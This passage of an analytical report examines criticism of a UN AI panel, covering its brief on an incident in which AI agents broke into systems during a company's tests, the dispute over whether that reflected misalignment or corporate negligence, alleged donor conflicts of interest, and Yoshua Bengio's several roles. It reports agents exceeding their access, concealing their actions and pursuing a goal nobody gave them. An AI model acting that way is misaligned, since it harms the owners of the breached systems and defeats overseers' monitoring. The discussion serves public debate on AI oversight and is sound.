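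The panel was partly to blame for the confusion. Its press release quotes one member, Qinghua Lu, as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". This sentence appears twice in the same quotation, both in the release and in the Hindustan Times, which evidently copied it. Many readers will know the brief only through such articles, so a press release needs the same care as the report it announces.

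On the day of the brief, members also warned against frightening people. A reporter asked about a former Anthropic employee who had said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Ressa and Bengio, who do not work for AI companies, made similar points, so the warning did not come only from someone who might seem self-interested. Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate.

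### Whether the incident showed misalignment or negligence

The panel had apparently taken some notice of complaints like Salvaggio's. It explained in the brief that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand, and that the behaviour these words described followed from "deliberate corporate choices". Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) were not satisfied. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they quote a later passage in which agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to benefit their group, and argue that the text that agents produce cannot reveal a motive because it reflects their training data and the input they receive.

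This criticism has some merit. A record of what the agents did can support a claim that their actions consistently served a goal, but "willingly" implies a mental state that no record of messages can establish. The panel's main concern does not depend on that word, though, because an agent that conceals its actions is hard to supervise whether or not it has intentions.

Tucker and colleagues also deny that the system failed. In their view, anyone who gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules should expect harmful shortcuts. They call the result corporate misbehaviour. In passages that Common Dreams quotes, the panel calls it misalignment because the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not given them.

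These accounts are compatible, because poor security can explain how the agents were able to break in and their training can explain why they tried. The panel did acknowledge the company's failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, but Tucker and colleagues are right that it paid more attention to the agents' behaviour.

The disagreement matters more for what governments should do. Tucker and colleagues think legal liability for misconduct is already sufficient grounds for action and does not depend on contested predictions of catastrophe. The panel also discussed liability, but noted that courts would struggle to decide who caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that one firm might be unable to pay for a very large loss. Liability seems well suited to incidents like this one, where the victim is known and the company can pay, but it offers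 less protection against a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible.

Tucker and colleagues object to the choice of incident and its interpretation, but they accept that the break-in happened. A fast, unedited publication could still be embarrassing if someone finds a factual error. The panel has promised to post updated versions and keep the earlier ones listed on the same web page, so readers will be able to see what has changed.

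### Ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic

Four days after the brief, the British news outlet Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), which alleged that the supposedly independent panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The full headline named OpenAI and Anthropic.

Financial records can show that a donor to the panel or one of its members has also invested in an AI company, but not that the donor changed what the panel wrote. To show that, a critic would need to point to an altered passage, omitted evidence, or a member who took part in a decision despite having an interest in the outcome.

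Whether a donor invested in the company or gave it a charitable grant also matters, because an investor gains if the company does well, while a grant-maker may gain nothing. A philanthropist might support both a company and its critics in the hope of making AI safer. Such donors could still influence what researchers study, but because they share a belief with the company, which is a different problem from having a financial interest in it.

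Some links between panel members and these companies are already public. *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a report on the nominations by the Slovak news agency SITA, lists Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Google has invested in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Even in these cases, the likely direction of any bias is not obvious. Google also competes with OpenAI directly, so it might welcome a brief that embarrassed OpenAI, while Microsoft might not.

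According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts", but people who see only the headline cannot tell what that means. UN rules require members to disclose their interests, so it would be unsurprising if the UN had acknowledged that some members have them. An admission that an interest had affected a finding, or that the UN had failed to deal with one it knew about, would be serious.

Guterres had already said in February that members would serve independently of any government, company or institution. Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings, reports that a UN official promised safeguards against conflicts of interest in the panel's dealings with private laboratories and said members would not be paid. Unpaid service removes one possible influence but makes members' other income more relevant. The UN could answer suspicions about particular members much more convincingly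 if it had published their declarations of interest.

### Yoshua Bengio's several roles

Besides his posts at the two assessments, Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer forms of AI, and founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, according to his United Nations biography. At the July briefing, he said that he and Ressa were active in policy discussions outside the panel because scientists' voices matter.

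There are good reasons to give such a person both posts. Few scientists have his standing, and he had experience running an international assessment when the UN panel began. He also seems able to separate his opinions from the evidence. He told reporters in July that progress in AI might continue, accelerate or stop within a month, and that he was agnostic about forecasts of AI improving itself within two years. The experiments on advocacy suggest that outspoken policy views would do little harm to his credibility with most Americans.

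The arrangement still has drawbacks besides making the two assessments less independent of each other. Bengio's prominence lets critics attribute any passage they dislike to him, as Salvaggio did with the definition of AI. Tucker and colleagues object to describing AI as "lying" and link this complaint to a post on Bengio's blog, which makes it harder for readers to separate his opinions from the panel's.

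The 2025 paper on superintelligent agents that the UN's science advisers listed also discusses whether a different kind of system, "Scientist AI", could be safer. A finding that current training methods produce dangerous agents strengthens the case for such alternatives, and therefore for the work of organisations like LawZero. Bengio may well have founded LawZero because he had already concluded that current methods were dangerous, so the finding does not show bias. But a reader could reasonably want other members to have the final say on passages about training methods.

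The InterAcademy Council distinguishes strong opinions from conflicts of interest, which is useful in Bengio's case. Other members can balance his opinions about catastrophic risk by arguing with him. His post at LawZero is a professional tie, though a public one, and the panel should manage it under the same rules as Barral's post at Google DeepMind.

### Accusations that point in different directions

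Critics accuse the assessments of being too close to the AI industry, too alarmed about AI, or both.

| Critic | Charge | Kind of attack | Alleged bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The UN has no authority over AI; it chose members without transparency | Mandate and procedure | Towards regulation and authoritarian governments |
| United States | None stated; it did not sign the 2026 Safety Report | Withdrawal of support | None stated |
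| Ukraine | A Russian member has ties to a state-owned bank | Participants | Towards Russia |
| Tucker and colleagues, July | No published declarations; unexplained priorities | Procedure | Possibly towards industry or catastrophic risk |
| flyingpenguin | Claims about Mythos rest on Anthropic and a partner | Use of evidence | Towards industry |
| Salvaggio | The definition of AI leaves out its makers | Findings and participants | Towards alarm, which helps industry |
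| Ahmed | Ties to donors who financed AI companies | Participants | Towards industry |
| Tucker and colleagues, October | The brief treats corporate failures as a technical mystery | Findings | Towards alarm, which helps industry |

Several of these critics discussed the findings, whereas the best-known attacks on Robert Watson and IARC's experts focused on the people themselves. Criticism of the findings is more useful to the panel, which can respond by correcting a definition or finding a better source.

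Salvaggio argues that warnings about terrifyingly powerful AI are free advertising for the companies that make it, and Tucker and colleagues also think that such stories hype the models. If they are right, even a panel that wanted to please the companies might issue warnings, and readers should discount them. Salvaggio therefore rejects the usual reasoning that industry ties are no reason to doubt a warning because companies prefer reassurance.

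The advertising argument is plausible for some findings. Companies do publicise what their models can do, and a report that AI reasons at an expert level may attract customers. The argument is less plausible for the September brief, because few companies would want a UN panel to conclude that basic security failed during their tests, which could encourage lawsuits and regulation.

Criticism from both sides should not reassure the panel, because each side may be right about different passages. A report can exaggerate remote dangers in one chapter and rely too heavily on company evidence in another.

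There are also fewer independent critics than critical articles. Tech Policy Press published Salvaggio's article, both articles by Tucker and colleagues, and the article on the Global AI Fund. The outlet disclosed that it had received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund is also a donor to the panel. It still published criticism of the panel's funding.

### Whether acceptance has changed

The United States backed the Safety Report in 2025 but not in 2026. Nothing links this change to any of the criticisms in the table, most of which came later and concerned a different body.

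No one can yet measure the effect of the attacks on the UN AI Panel. Nobody surveyed public trust in the panel before the Byline Times report, so a survey now could not show a fall. The February vote showed governments' views before the panel had published anything, and they have not voted on its members since. Guterres's praise for the brief does not indicate growing support, because he had championed the panel from the start.

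The panel is about to lose that champion. In November, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) noted that Guterres is leaving after ten years, at a critical time for AI governance. His successor will matter to the panel because the Secretary-General proposes its members. The change comes shortly before governments meet for the next Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, where the panel expects them to discuss its findings.
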